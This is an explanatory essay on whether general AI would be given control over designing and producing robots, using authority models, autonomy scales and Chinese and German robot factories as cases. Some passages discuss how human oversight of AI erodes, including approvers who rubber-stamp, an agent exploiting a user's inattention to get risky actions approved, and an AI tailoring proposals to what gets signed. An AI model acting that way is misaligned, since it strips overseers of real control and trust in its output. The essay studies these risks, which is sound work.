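# Whether artificial general intelligence would be given control over the design and production of robots, and who would decide

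## How robots are designed and made, and what general AI is

A robot reaches a factory or a shop only after many decisions about its body, its parts, how many to build and who will use it. People at robot companies, parts suppliers, customer organisations and ministries make nearly all of these decisions today. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a name for an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. Since most of the decisions behind a robot are intellectual work, AGI could in principle take over many of them. Whether anyone would let it is a separate question, and it is hard to argue about in the abstract because "control over robots" covers several powers that different people hold.

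### What counts as AGI

The definition just given is one of several. In *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2025) defines AGI much more strictly, as an AI that exceeds the intellect of every human. He also reports that researchers disagree about whether AGI must include embodied AI, meaning AI that learns from its physical surroundings and acts on them. If it must, no system would qualify until robots matched people's spatial understanding and motor skills.

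Definitions of AGI differ partly because "most intellectual work" doesn't specify which work, how skilled a person to compare with, or how much help is allowed. They also differ on whether an AGI must have a body, and this disagreement matters more for robots than for most other arguments about AGI. If desk work is enough, somebody could build an AGI that can lay out a gearbox but can't pick up a screwdriver, and it would need existing machines and people to carry out its designs. If the definition requires a body, somebody will already have built excellent robots by the time AGI exists, and much of the design work that a company might hand over will already be done. The desk-work definition leaves open whether AGI would be given control over that work, which is a reason to prefer it here.

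### What counts as a robot

*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* defines a robot as an engineered physical thing that can sense itself or the world around it and can act physically on that world. The definition includes self-driving cars, drones, warehouse arms and the instruments that a surgeon steers from a console. Some of these contain no AI. They all have actuators (the motors and grippers that produce movement), sensors, a control system that turns sensor readings into commands, a structure, a power source, and computing fast enough for tasks such as stopping an arm when a person steps close.

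The two kinds of robot that matter most here are industrial robots and humanoids, which people often confuse. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade association, bases its statistics on an international standard that defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". In practice, this is usually an arm on a fixed base. According to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, the federation's criteria require a humanoid to look like a person and operate autonomously in places designed for people, but not to have legs.

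The argument for humanoids is that doorways, tools and workbenches already fit the human body. The Stanford review gives humanoids only qualified support, because other machines are better at repetitive assembly and moving materials, and average prices for humanoids ran as high as $200,000 in 2024. It describes some humanoids as ready for simple assembly and inspection.

### From a specification to a software update

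AgiBot, a Chinese company that ships more humanoid robots than any other, told Global Times that building a prototype, designing a product fit for mass production, and setting up supply chains, quality control, delivery and maintenance are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). The list is a fair summary of the work, although AgiBot was advertising its own competence.

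Late in 2026 another Chinese company, UBTech, unveiled the Walker S3, a humanoid for factory work. 聯合新聞網's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長* lists it at 174 cm tall and 59.3 kg, with 51 degrees of freedom (independent movements of its joints), a walking speed of up to two metres a second, up to eight hours of continuous work and batteries that can be swapped in 30 seconds. The maker's management normally chooses these specifications, taking into account what large customers will pay for. The Walker S line is mainly for car and electronics plants, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

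Engineers then turn the specification into joints, circuit boards and software, and each choice constrains the others. According to the Stanford review, a robot's form largely determines what it can do, how safe it is near people, what it costs to make and how easy it is to repair. The new Walker is about 14 per cent lighter than its predecessor, and its arms and hands come off quickly, which shortens repairs by 76 per cent according to the published figures. Its software is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Engineers train such a model on recordings of robots doing tasks, usually with a person steering the robot remotely, and these recordings are scarce. The Stanford review says the largest robot datasets contain about a million recorded attempts at a task, while a language model is trained on trillions of words and word fragments.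 Simulated practice costs less, but it reproduces the real world poorly unless engineers calibrate it with a lot of real data.

*Design authority* is the power to decide which robot a company builds, including its body, parts and software. It usually belongs to the maker, whose chief engineer makes the day-to-day decisions, but the maker can share it with the buyer. Booster Robotics, for example, sells cheap programmable humanoids, mostly to developers, schools and competition teams. It designs the body but leaves much of the behaviour to the buyer. A company can also use humanoids it didn't design. Sexton notes that the ones in Amazon's warehouses came from Agility Robotics.

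Building a robot requires motors to move the joints, gears to reduce the motors' speed and increase their force, batteries for power and chips to run the software. Global Times' *China's hidden robotics engine* (2026) describes some unexpected suppliers of these and other parts. Ningbo Dechang began with vacuum-cleaner motors and now delivers small batches of joint motors for robot hands. Avonflow, best known for heated towel rails, has a subsidiary with an order for load-bearing joint parts from a North American humanoid company. Jiangsu Leili makes the small ironless motors that drive robot fingers, and one common type of hand needs 15 or 16 of them. Robot parts made up 0.77 per cent of Leili's sales in the first half of 2026.

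The robot company's purchasing staff choose a supplier and approve the part, but the supplier decides whether to pay for a new production line. A supplier that earns less than 1% of its revenue from robots can refuse without losing much income. Finding suppliers is harder for a robot maker with an unusual design. Elon Musk has said that almost every component of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, is new and that no supply chain for them exists yet, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, a Bulgarian news report.

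The maker or a contract manufacturer assembles the robots, and the managers of the plant decide the tooling, the order of work and the shifts. The maker's quality staff decide whether each unit is fit to ship, and outside bodies set the standards it has to meet. In China, the industry ministry does a fair amount of this standard-setting. 高 (2026), in *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*, reports that the ministry plans a new edition of its guidelines for humanoid standards and more monitoring and testing of product quality, cybersecurity and data security. The ministry also encourages shops and other businesses to let robots be tried out on their premises, under a government scheme that already covers more than 300 kinds of setting.

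*Process authority* is the power to decide how a robot is made (the tooling, the suppliers, the schedule). It is probably split among more parties than any other power in the chain. Avonflow's customer can specify a joint part to the hundredth of a millimetre and still have little say over how the workshop makes it. The party with the right to choose does not always determine what happens.

The maker's board and whoever finances the company normally decide how many robots to build. This is *volume authority*, which also covers decisions to build new factories, so arguments about robots that build robots begin here. UBTech, for example, raised its forecast of Walker S shipments for 2026 to 5,000. Meeting a target like that depends on suppliers as well as the board. If each of 5,000 robots had two of the hands that Leili supplies motors for, the maker would need 150,000 to 160,000 finger motors.

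Governments also influence how many robots are made, but less directly than headlines suggest. Wei Wei, an official at the Chinese ministry, said in October 2026 that the country expected to produce more than 100,000 humanoids that year, which is a forecast rather than an order. China has more than 140 humanoid manufacturers, and companies such as UBTech and Unitree announce their own targets. The state contributes money, standards and places to test the robots. Fortune (2026) describes the support for start-ups as massive, in line with the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. This support can lead a company to raise its target without the ministry setting it.

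The last power is *release authority*, or deciding who receives a finished robot, what it may do, and when to switch it off. For example, He Xiaopeng, who runs the carmaker XPeng, said in November that the company would test the first mass-produced units of its humanoid, IRON, in some of its own shops in the first quarter of 2027 and launch it for outside business customers in the second quarter. A sale gives much of this authority to the buyer. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, expected AgiBot to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026, and these presumably do what the parks' managers want.

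A robot's maker rarely gives up all control at delivery, because the software keeps changing afterwards. Galbot, whose robots staff unattended shops and work in pharmacies, continually revises its control system with data from real sales. An update can change a robot's behaviour more than a new arm would. So a company that can still send updates keeps some design authority, and arguably some release authority, over machines it no longer owns. The Stanford review says that as humanoids grow more autonomous, users should still be able to override or alter what they do.

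### How many robots there are

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that 5 million industrial robots were in use in factories in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier and more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new ones in 2025, including 354,000 in China and almost 38,500 in the United States, the second-largest market. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. It separately counts professional service robots, which carry goods or clean floors for businesses, and almost 250,000 of those shipped in 2025.

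Humanoids are a much smaller business, and estimates of its size vary widely. For 2025 the federation counted about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional service use, excluding consumer and military models. Omdia, a research firm cited by Fortune, counted more than 13,000. Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ even more. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 shipments worldwide, nearly four times as many as a year before. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that count alongside 19,100 from another research firm and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance, which counted only Chinese sellers. According to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026), the head of a national industry body claimed over 40,000 for China, or 97 per cent of the world total.

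The difference partly reflects what each source counts. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC gives China over 19,000 shipments and only 77.9 per cent of the world total. The lower share would make sense if IDC sorts robots by where the buyer is and the industry body sorts them by where the maker is. But that can't explain the gap between the world totals, which are about 24,000 humanoids by IDC's numbers and about 41,000 by the industry body's. A body that represents manufacturers has some reason to count generously, so the research firms' lower range seems the safer guide, though their methods may well miss small makers.

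Counterpoint later counted 38,000 robots for the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, the total for the year would be above 50,000 but well short of the Chinese government's figure of 100,000, unless officials count differently or many robots go into storage.

Shipment figures also overstate how much work humanoids do. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said that many of those sold in 2025 did nothing productive. Research institutes bought them, as did companies that wanted data for training AI models. Carmakers were running pilots with a handful or a few dozen per plant. A year later, Counterpoint found that the growth came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, while humanoids in manufacturing and warehouses were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Anyone who took control of the world's robot production now would mostly control the production of industrial arms.

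A company could give an AI system some of the four powers over robots (design, process, volume and release) and keep the others. It could let the system redesign a robot's hand while its board sets the production target, or let the system schedule the assembly line without giving it a say in who gets the robots. Two questions therefore apply to each power: whether any company or government would give it to a general AI, and which people or institutions would make that decision.

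## Degrees of control, from advice to the final say

"The AI controls the factory" could mean that software schedules the machines, that a manager always approves the software's purchase recommendations, or that nobody on the site can stop the software. The claim is true or false only once the speaker specifies the decision and the options involved. Under a workable definition, an AI controls a decision if a different output from the AI would have led to a different result, and the people who could have changed that result would in practice have let it stand.

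### Five rights over one decision

Suppose a maker of humanoids is considering a new hand for its robot. The present hand has 16 finger motors. The new one has 12, which makes it cheaper and lighter but weakens its grip. Someone has to *propose* the new hand, and someone has to *decide* whether to use it, the old hand or another candidate. A person with a *veto* can stop this hand but can't put another in its place. A person with the right to *inspect* can see the drawings, the test results and the designs that the proposer rejected. A person with the right to *revoke* can take away the AI's permission to propose or choose later hands.

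A company can give these rights to different parties. The AI could propose designs, the chief engineer decide, a safety officer hold a veto and the board keep the right to revoke. The right to propose also gives the AI influence over the decision, because it chooses the options. If it submits three candidates that all have 12 motors, the engineer can choose freely among them but has no say over the number of motors. She would have to inspect the designs the AI rejected to learn that one had 16.

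### How an adviser comes to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In ordinary companies, different people often hold the two. Shareholders have limited control over their board, the board may defer to the top executives, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole attribute this to a difference in knowledge. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

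In their model, a superior and a subordinate search among several projects that look alike at first. Put the chief engineer in the superior's place and an AI in the subordinate's. Let B be the profit from the hand that is best for the company, E the probability that the engineer works out for herself which hand that is, and e the probability that the AI works out how the candidates compare. The AI recommends the hand that scores best on its own objective, and on average that hand earns the company a fraction α of B. An engineer who knows the answer picks the best hand. If she doesn't know and the AI does, she signs its recommendation, because αB is better than nothing and a hand picked at random could be a disaster. The company's expected return is

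EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of the engineer's time. The AI has real authority in the cases that the middle term covers, so it effectively makes a share (1 − E)e of the decisions.

The engineer also chooses how much to investigate. A little more investigation is worth (1 − eα)B to her, the difference between the value of the best hand and the value she can expect from the AI's advice anyway. She stops when the extra effort outweighs that gain, so she investigates less when the AI is a better adviser.

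In an invented example, α is 0.8 and g(E) is BE², so each extra bit of certainty takes more effort than the last. With a human design team that works out the answer half the time, the chief engineer makes 30 per cent of the choices herself and signs the team's recommendation in another 35 per cent. In the rest, nobody knows enough to act. If an AI that works out the answer 95 per cent of the time replaces the team, the chief engineer still has the final say, but she makes only 12 per cent of the choices herself and signs the AI's recommendation in 84 per cent.

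The AI decides more when the engineer is overloaded. If the same engineer must divide her attention among ten such decisions (hands, knees, batteries and so on), she makes about 1 per cent of the choices herself and the AI's share rises to 94 per cent. Aghion and Tirole also show that urgency leads to cursory checks, because investigating delays sales, so a product that will soon be obsolete gets the least scrutiny.

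The formal right to overrule the AI seems to be worth little in this example. It makes a difference only when the engineer and the AI both know the answer and disagree, so with everyone's effort held fixed it is worth Ee(1 − α)B, or about 2 per cent of B. But the calculation assumes that the AI's preferred hand is never worse for the company than no new hand. Aghion and Tirole note that full delegation can be a bad choice if the subordinate could impose something very harmful, which here could be a hand that crushes people's fingers. They also point out that where such options exist, a superior who knows little still has some power, because she can refuse to sign until the subordinate rules out the harmful ones with evidence she can verify. The right to inspect can therefore be useful to an engineer who couldn't design a better hand herself.

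Part of Aghion and Tirole's theory fits an AI badly because they were writing about people. They argue that a superior can gain by giving up the right to overrule a subordinate, because the subordinate works harder on proposals that nobody can reject. Software presumably doesn't need this encouragement, so one of the usual reasons for granting formal authority doesn't apply. Their explanation of rubber-stamping still applies, since it requires only that the subordinate know more than the superior and have roughly compatible objectives.

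Real authority is harder to observe than a signature. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, looking at who benefits from the decisions, and finding out whose favour others in the organisation seek. The count can mislead, because a subordinate who expects a refusal won't make the proposal. An AI trained on past approvals could likewise propose only designs the engineer tends to sign, and she would then approve nearly all of them even though her taste still shaped them. To test whether she is still judging the designs or approving whatever she receives, a company could add some deliberately inferior hand designs to the queue and count how many she signs.

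### Two scales, applied to a robot's hand

Engineers were grading the division of work between people and computers long before there were AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves). *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out a ten-level scale that is still widely used. At level 1 the person gets no help from the computer. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then always tells the person. At level 8 it tells the person afterwards only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

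Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant gives preferences and feedback to an agent that leads the work. The agent contacts an approver only when it needs something, such as a password or consent to a consequential step. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these roles to sort companies' in-house agents by risk.

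The scales line up only roughly when applied to the replacement of the hand:

| What happens | Ten-level scale | User's role |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers design the hand and ask the AI for options | 2 or 3 | Operator |
| Engineers and the AI split the design work | No clear equivalent | Collaborator |
| The AI leads the design and asks engineers what they want | About 4 | Consultant |
| The AI completes the design and orders the tooling once an engineer signs | 5 | Approver |
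| The AI orders the tooling unless an engineer objects within two days | 6 | Between approver and observer |
| The AI changes the hand and logs what it did | 7 or 8 | Observer |

A single number for the whole decision hides how control varies between its parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions that can each be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. For the hand, these would be collecting reports of broken fingers, finding out which joint fails, choosing the new design and ordering the tooling. A cautious company might automate the gathering and analysis but leave the selection to its chief engineer, and it would probably call the result human control. But if everything she knows about the broken fingers comes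 from the AI, her E has fallen, and the AI has gained some real authority over the selection even though no one automated it.

Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study the control of complex industrial processes, report that such scales have been of little use in predicting how well people and automation perform together. A robot factory is more like those processes than like a laboratory task, so it is safer to use the scales to describe who may do what than to predict how well the arrangement will work.

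Researchers also disagree about whether an AI's capability determines its level of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, on which higher levels of autonomy become possible as AI systems approach AGI. It adds that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, and can let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. They seem right about formal authority, since a company doesn't have to let an AI order tooling, however capable it is. Their argument is weaker for real authority. A developer can require the user's approval but can't control how carefully the user reviews each request, and the model above suggests that users become less careful as the AI improves.

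Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for approvers, along with the possibility that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's could exploit the user's inattention to get risky actions approved. Their proposed test of autonomy measures how much an agent depends on people, which doesn't establish who has the final say. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds human help until the agent passes some threshold, and grades it by the amount of help it needed. An agent that needs no help could still work under an engineer who rejects half its designs.

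Both scales also leave out who sets the goal. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) use an older three-level scale, on which an AI goes from achieving set objectives, to adapting to a changing environment, to developing its own objectives. They argue that nobody should allow the top level without responsible human oversight. An AI could replace the robot's hand without human involvement while still pursuing the board's objective of a cheaper hand with a given grip. If it could also decide that the robot should do different work and needed no hands, it would have much more of the design authority.

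### What approval does to the approver

The engineer in the model sensibly rubber-stamps recommendations because learning more would take more effort than it is worth. But people also accept automated recommendations when contrary evidence is in front of them and easy to read, which psychologists call automation bias. The model's forecast of human influence is therefore too high, since even an engineer with the right information may not use it.

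An engineer who approves robot hands for five years without designing one may become worse at judging them. In 1983 the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described the spread of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". *Automation* (2003), a design guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration, warns that less active involvement may harm a user's understanding, slow the response to emergencies and, over time, erode knowledge and skill.

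People may stay more alert when automation leaves them a substantial step to perform. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment that compared manual control with two degrees of automation in a simulated weapons task. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot kept control over firing. Tracking errors were highest under manual control, but responses on a monitoring task were faster under partial automation than under full automation. Firing is a discrete and memorable act, though, and an engineer who approves dozens of drawings of robot parts each week would probably pay less attention to each approval.

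Careful review can also hide a decline in the system being reviewed, because the reviewer's corrections keep the finished work good. Azevedo (2026) calls this masking in *Minimal Oversight*. In one of his examples, the system is right two-thirds of the time and the reviewer catches 70 per cent of its errors, so 90 per cent of the finished work is right. If the system's own accuracy fell by ten percentage points, the accuracy of the finished work would fall by only three. A board that judged the AI by the robot hands that reached production would overrate it and might give it more authority. Azevedo proposes keeping a separate record of the AI's uncorrected proposals.

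He also calculates how much review a weak system needs. If the system is right 55 per cent of the time and the reviewer catches 65 per cent of the errors she looks at, she has to review at least 85 per cent of the output for 80 per cent of it to be right. The figures come from a mathematical model by an independent researcher, who tested it mostly in simulation, and real design errors are unlikely to be as uniform as the model assumes. Still, an engineer who investigates one proposal in eight reviews far less than 85 per cent of them.

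### Meaningful human control

In the debate over autonomous weapons, diplomats and lawyers faced the same gap between having a right and being able to use it. Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and that it became a central theme of United Nations talks the following year. They say that such control requires people to understand how a system reaches its decisions, to be able to intervene effectively when it drifts from its goals or creates a serious risk, and to be able to trace responsibility for the outcome to a person.

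The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven have tried to make the idea more exact. As Liu and Xu describe their account, the mechanism behind an action must respond to reasons for and against the action, and someone must own that mechanism and so be answerable for what it does. For the robot's hand, evidence that the new fingers trap children's hands would have to change the design, and an identifiable person would have to answer for the process if the design stayed the same.

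Critics mainly complain that the term is vague. Liu and Xu report that it has no universally accepted definition and no place in existing international humanitarian law, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. Governments can all endorse the phrase while disagreeing about what it would require them to do. The critics have a strong case against using it alone as a legal standard, but it is easier to make specific inside a company. Besides giving her signature, the chief engineer would need to be able to explain why the hand has 12 motors, have the test results before the company pays for tooling, and be able to stop the order without losing her job.

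### Four hard cases

A manager who signs every proposal unread has formal authority over the hand's design but no real authority. The AI controls the design, because a different proposal would have produced a different hand. The manager has not delegated the decision, though, since she could start reading tomorrow and reject the next design. Aghion and Tirole distinguish such a manager from a superior who is informed and deliberately lets minor matters pass to build a reputation for restraint. The two superiors' records are identical until a dangerous proposal arrives and only the informed one stops it.

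An AI that has authority only over the schedule can still affect the number of robots built. Suppose a plant builds 20 robots a day, works 20 days in a four-week period and loses a day whenever it switches between two models. The plant builds 320 robots if the AI schedules four switches and 380 if it schedules one. The schedule determines output within that range, even if the board believes that it alone does. How much control the AI has over output depends on when the board would step in. If the board would step in at anything under 370, the AI controls output only between 370 and 380. If the board would accept any number, the AI controls the full range. The AI does not decide whether to build another factory in either case.

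An AI can control an assembly line even when people do all the physical work, though their labor is easy to mistake for human control. In terms of Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions, the company has automated choosing actions but left people to carry them out. The economist Herbert Simon, whom Aghion and Tirole quote, defined authority as a worker's acceptance of the boss's choice within a limited set of actions. By that definition, the AI has authority over the line as long as workers accept its choices, whether or not it makes them more productive. The formal authority presumably remains with the employer who told them to obey. A worker's refusal is a veto only if it stops the work. If the AI reassigns the task a minute later, the refusal changes only who does it.

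The last case is an owner who could switch the AI off only by closing the company, perhaps because no remaining employee can run the plant without it. She still has some control, because she can revoke the AI's authority. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation: the subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior can reverse the result only by accepting a large loss. They compare it to a president whom a legislature can remove only by impeachment. A rational owner uses such a right only when she expects to lose more by leaving things alone than by acting. If closure would cost her $1 billion, she will put up with a badly designed robot hand that costs $50 million in repairs and lost sales. Her right to switch the AI off protects her against a ruinous decision, if she recognises it in time, but it leaves ordinary decisions, such as the hand's design, almost entirely to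 the AI.

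## What AI systems already decide in the design and making of robots

Software already makes some decisions about robots, mostly about how to make them. In research laboratories, programs have designed whole robot bodies that people then built. In factories, software schedules the work and checks the screws. At the companies described here, managers still choose how many robots to build and who gets them.

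### Designing a body by search

An automatic design program describes a robot's body as data, such as a list of bars and motors, and scores each candidate in simulation. The score might be the distance the robot walks in ten seconds. But good legs fall over under a bad controller (the software that moves them), so the program also has to find a controller that suits each body. If S(b, c) is the score of body b with controller c, the program is looking for the body with the highest value of

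F(b) = max over c of S(b, c).

Trying 1,000 controllers on each of 1,000 bodies takes a million simulated runs, so programs usually cut the search for controllers short. This favours bodies that are easy to control over bodies that would walk better after a longer search.

Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack took this method from simulation to working machines in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000). Their program began with 200 empty designs, made random changes to bars, motors and a small neural network, and kept the candidates that moved farthest. After several hundred generations, a 3D printer made the best designs, and people did little more than snap in the motors. Some of the printed machines covered much less ground than their simulated versions because the simulator had left out things that affected movement on a real floor.

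By 2023 the search for a working design had become far shorter. In *Efficient automatic design of robots*, Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues used a simulator that calculates how each small change of shape would alter the distance walked, so their program could improve the whole body at once instead of guessing. The program started with a block that couldn't walk. After about ten attempts, which took 26 seconds on a laptop, it had a design that walked half its own length every second. The design had legs, though nobody had told the program to use them. The researchers cast it in silicone and moved it by pumping air through it.

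Later systems add generative models, which propose plausible shapes from the start. *Text2Robot*, which Ringel and colleagues presented in 2025, takes a written description of a four-legged robot, generates a body shape within minutes and then spends up to a day adjusting the body and its controller together. Unlike many earlier programs, it also leaves room for real motors and electronics. In the same year, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a generative model to reshape parts of a jumping robot. The model produced 500 candidates, a simulator picked the best 12, and the team repeated the cycle several times. The resulting robot had curved links instead of the straight ones in the engineers' own design, and it jumped 41 per cent higher.

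Language models have also taken on part of the software design. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward functions, the formulas that score a controller's movements during training. GPT-4 read the simulator's code and wrote several formulas. The computer trained a controller on each, and GPT-4 revised the formulas based on the results. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks. This goes a little further than searching for a body, because the AI wrote the score that the search maximised. People still described each task and chose how to measure success.

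In all of these experiments, people set the purpose, the materials and the range of possible designs, and decided whether to build the winner. Within that range, in practice the program mostly determined the design. The engineers could have rejected the curved links, but they had little reason to once the simulator ranked them first.

A commercial humanoid is much harder to design this way. XPeng's IRON has 76 degrees of freedom, according to Engadget's *XPENG's Iron humanoid robot walked out immediately after being assembled*. With five possible motors for each, there would be about 10⁵³ combinations, even before considering the skeleton or the skin. That number alone wouldn't stop a program that follows gradients instead of trying every combination. Scoring the designs is probably the harder problem, because a company cares about repair costs, injuries and whether a supplier will open a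 new production line, and a physics simulator can't calculate most of that.

The robot companies' published arrangements concern tools for engineers. heise's *Siemens to help UBTech with mass production of humanoid robots* reports that, under an agreement of March 2026, Siemens supplies UBTech with software for product design, simulation, process planning and manufacturing management. Gasgoo's *UBTECH partners with Siemens to advance digital transformation of humanoid robots* adds that Siemens will draw up a technical roadmap for UBTech, from research to mass production. Any outside influence over UBTech's robots gained through this deal went to Siemens staff.

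### UBTech's plant in Liuzhou

On 12 September 2026 UBTech started production at a plant in Liuzhou, southern China, that it advertises as robots building robots. The plant covers 14,000 square metres and makes Walker S humanoids and another industrial series, the Cruzr. *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* (张 and 刘, 2026) gives the fullest account of the work, though it relies heavily on the company. Cruzr robots unstack boxes, load parts and carry materials. They use 3D vision to handle slipped boxes and varied stacks.

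Final assembly depends on different machines: collaborative arms, powered lifting aids, driverless carts and worktables that rotate 360 degrees. The robots that UBTech sells therefore mostly fetch and carry for the machines and people that assemble new ones, so the phrase "robots building robots" overstates their role. Speed may be one reason for this division of labour. UBTech said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to *UBTech*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

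People work in the plant too. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026) describes the robots as working alongside human staff, and *Nhà máy UBTech ứng dụng bản sao số*, in the Vietnamese provincial newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, mentions technicians at the turning worktables. The Russian-language news site Mixnews points out that UBTech has not disclosed how much of the work its robots do by themselves.

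Software does more to run the plant than the humanoids do. UBTech and Siemens developed a manufacturing operations management system called Yanshee MOM, which UBTech calls the factory's "smart brain". According to the company statement in Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’*, the system schedules work orders, distributes materials and monitors quality. It also tracks each robot by serial number, so a manager can trace a faulty joint to its batch and to the measurements taken during assembly. Such scheduling and tracking software is much older than language models, and the functions UBTech lists don't require a general AI.

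Each robot has more than 2,000 screws, of over 50 types. An automatic system supplies each screw, matches the tightening force to it, tightens it and sends the record to Yanshee MOM. At one robot every ten minutes, the system tightens about 96,000 screws in an eight-hour shift, too many for an inspector to approve one at a time. Engineers would have to set the permitted forces in advance and let the system apply them, and they would presumably look at individual screws only when the records showed a fault. In this small part of process authority, people still set the rules but no longer make the individual decisions.

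Engineers and software shared the work of laying out the plant more evenly. UBTech and Siemens built a full-scale digital copy of the workshop, including its workstations, shelves and driverless carts, and Báo Hà Tĩnh says engineers used it to find bottlenecks before making physical changes. Siemens says engineers can use a related product to check whether a humanoid can reach a tool, how much time charging takes up, and which humanoid suits a task. The software works out the consequences of a layout, and the engineers choose which layout to use. How much control they have over that choice depends on whether they can tell when the simulation is wrong.

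When parts run short, the order in which the software releases jobs for Walker and Cruzr robots determines which customers wait. The company statement lists the system's tasks but not who can overrule its schedule or how often anyone does.

### Other plants where robots make robots

XPeng launched its production line for IRON on 8 September 2026, and the first robot walked off it unaided. XPeng says machines carry out more than 80 per cent of the line's core manufacturing processes, both in Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) and in its own announcement the next day (XPENG, 2026). This is more than UBTech has disclosed, but it is a share of processes, not of work. If machines did eight of ten core processes in five minutes each and people spent an hour on each of the other two, the line would be 80 per cent automated by count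 but 25 per cent by time. The company also chooses which processes count as "core".

Engadget notes that XPeng did not reveal the production line's output or how much testing preceded the walk. A robot walking off the line shows that it can walk, but this provides little evidence about who or what decides how the line runs.

At Foshan, also in southern China, the robot company Leju and the equipment maker Dongfang Precision opened a line in March 2026. Qiu (2026), in *Automated humanoids production line in place*, calls it the country's first automated line for humanoids with a capacity above 10,000 a year. Newsgd's *China's first automated humanoid robot line, with 10,000-unit annual capacity, starts production* reports that it has 24 precision assembly processes, which it describes as "fully digitalized", and 77 inspection and testing procedures. But the German industry blog Xpert.Digital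 reports that workers wire the sensitive electronics, adjust the workstations and clamp finished robots into the test rigs. A blog is weak evidence for what happens on a factory floor, but these are plausible jobs for people to keep, since loose cables are hard for robots to handle.

A German plant divides the work similarly. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* that robots at Agile Robots in Munich assemble other robots, including the company's Agile ONE humanoid, while people still do the hands and the final assembly. People still do the fiddly work in both places, but they don't necessarily make the decisions.

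### What a schedule can do to output

UBTech plans for more than 10,000 robots a year at Liuzhou, with one leaving the line every ten minutes. Each robot spends much longer than that in the plant, including over four hours of testing. At one every ten minutes, 10,000 robots take about 1,667 hours, or roughly 208 eight-hour shifts. If the line never stopped, it would make 52,560 a year, so running it for more hours could raise output about fivefold without new machinery.

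The Foshan line has the same advertised annual capacity but finishes a robot only every 30 minutes. The table compares the two lines at their design rates, assuming 250 working days a year in the first two rows.

| Running time | Liuzhou, robots a year | Foshan, robots a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| One eight-hour shift | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| Two eight-hour shifts | 24,000 | 8,000 |
| Without stopping, all year | 52,560 | 17,520 |

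UBTech could meet its plan at Liuzhou with one shift and have time left over. Foshan needs about 5,000 hours to make its 10,000 robots, or almost 14 hours every day. Although the two lines look equally large in a press release, whoever set the hours would have much more room to raise production at Liuzhou than at Foshan.

Limits on testing, storage and parts would stop a scheduling program from using that room. If each robot occupies a test place for four hours and six robots finish every hour, the plant needs at least 24 places. Storage would run out sooner. Global Times reports that the automated warehouse holds 112 robots, which is less than 19 hours of output, so a line running day and night would soon have to stop unless the plant shipped about 144 robots a day. Parts would also have to arrive five times as fast. Pang Jianxin, a vice president of UBTech, told Global Times that making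 complex components in quantity would be extremely difficult without China's suppliers.

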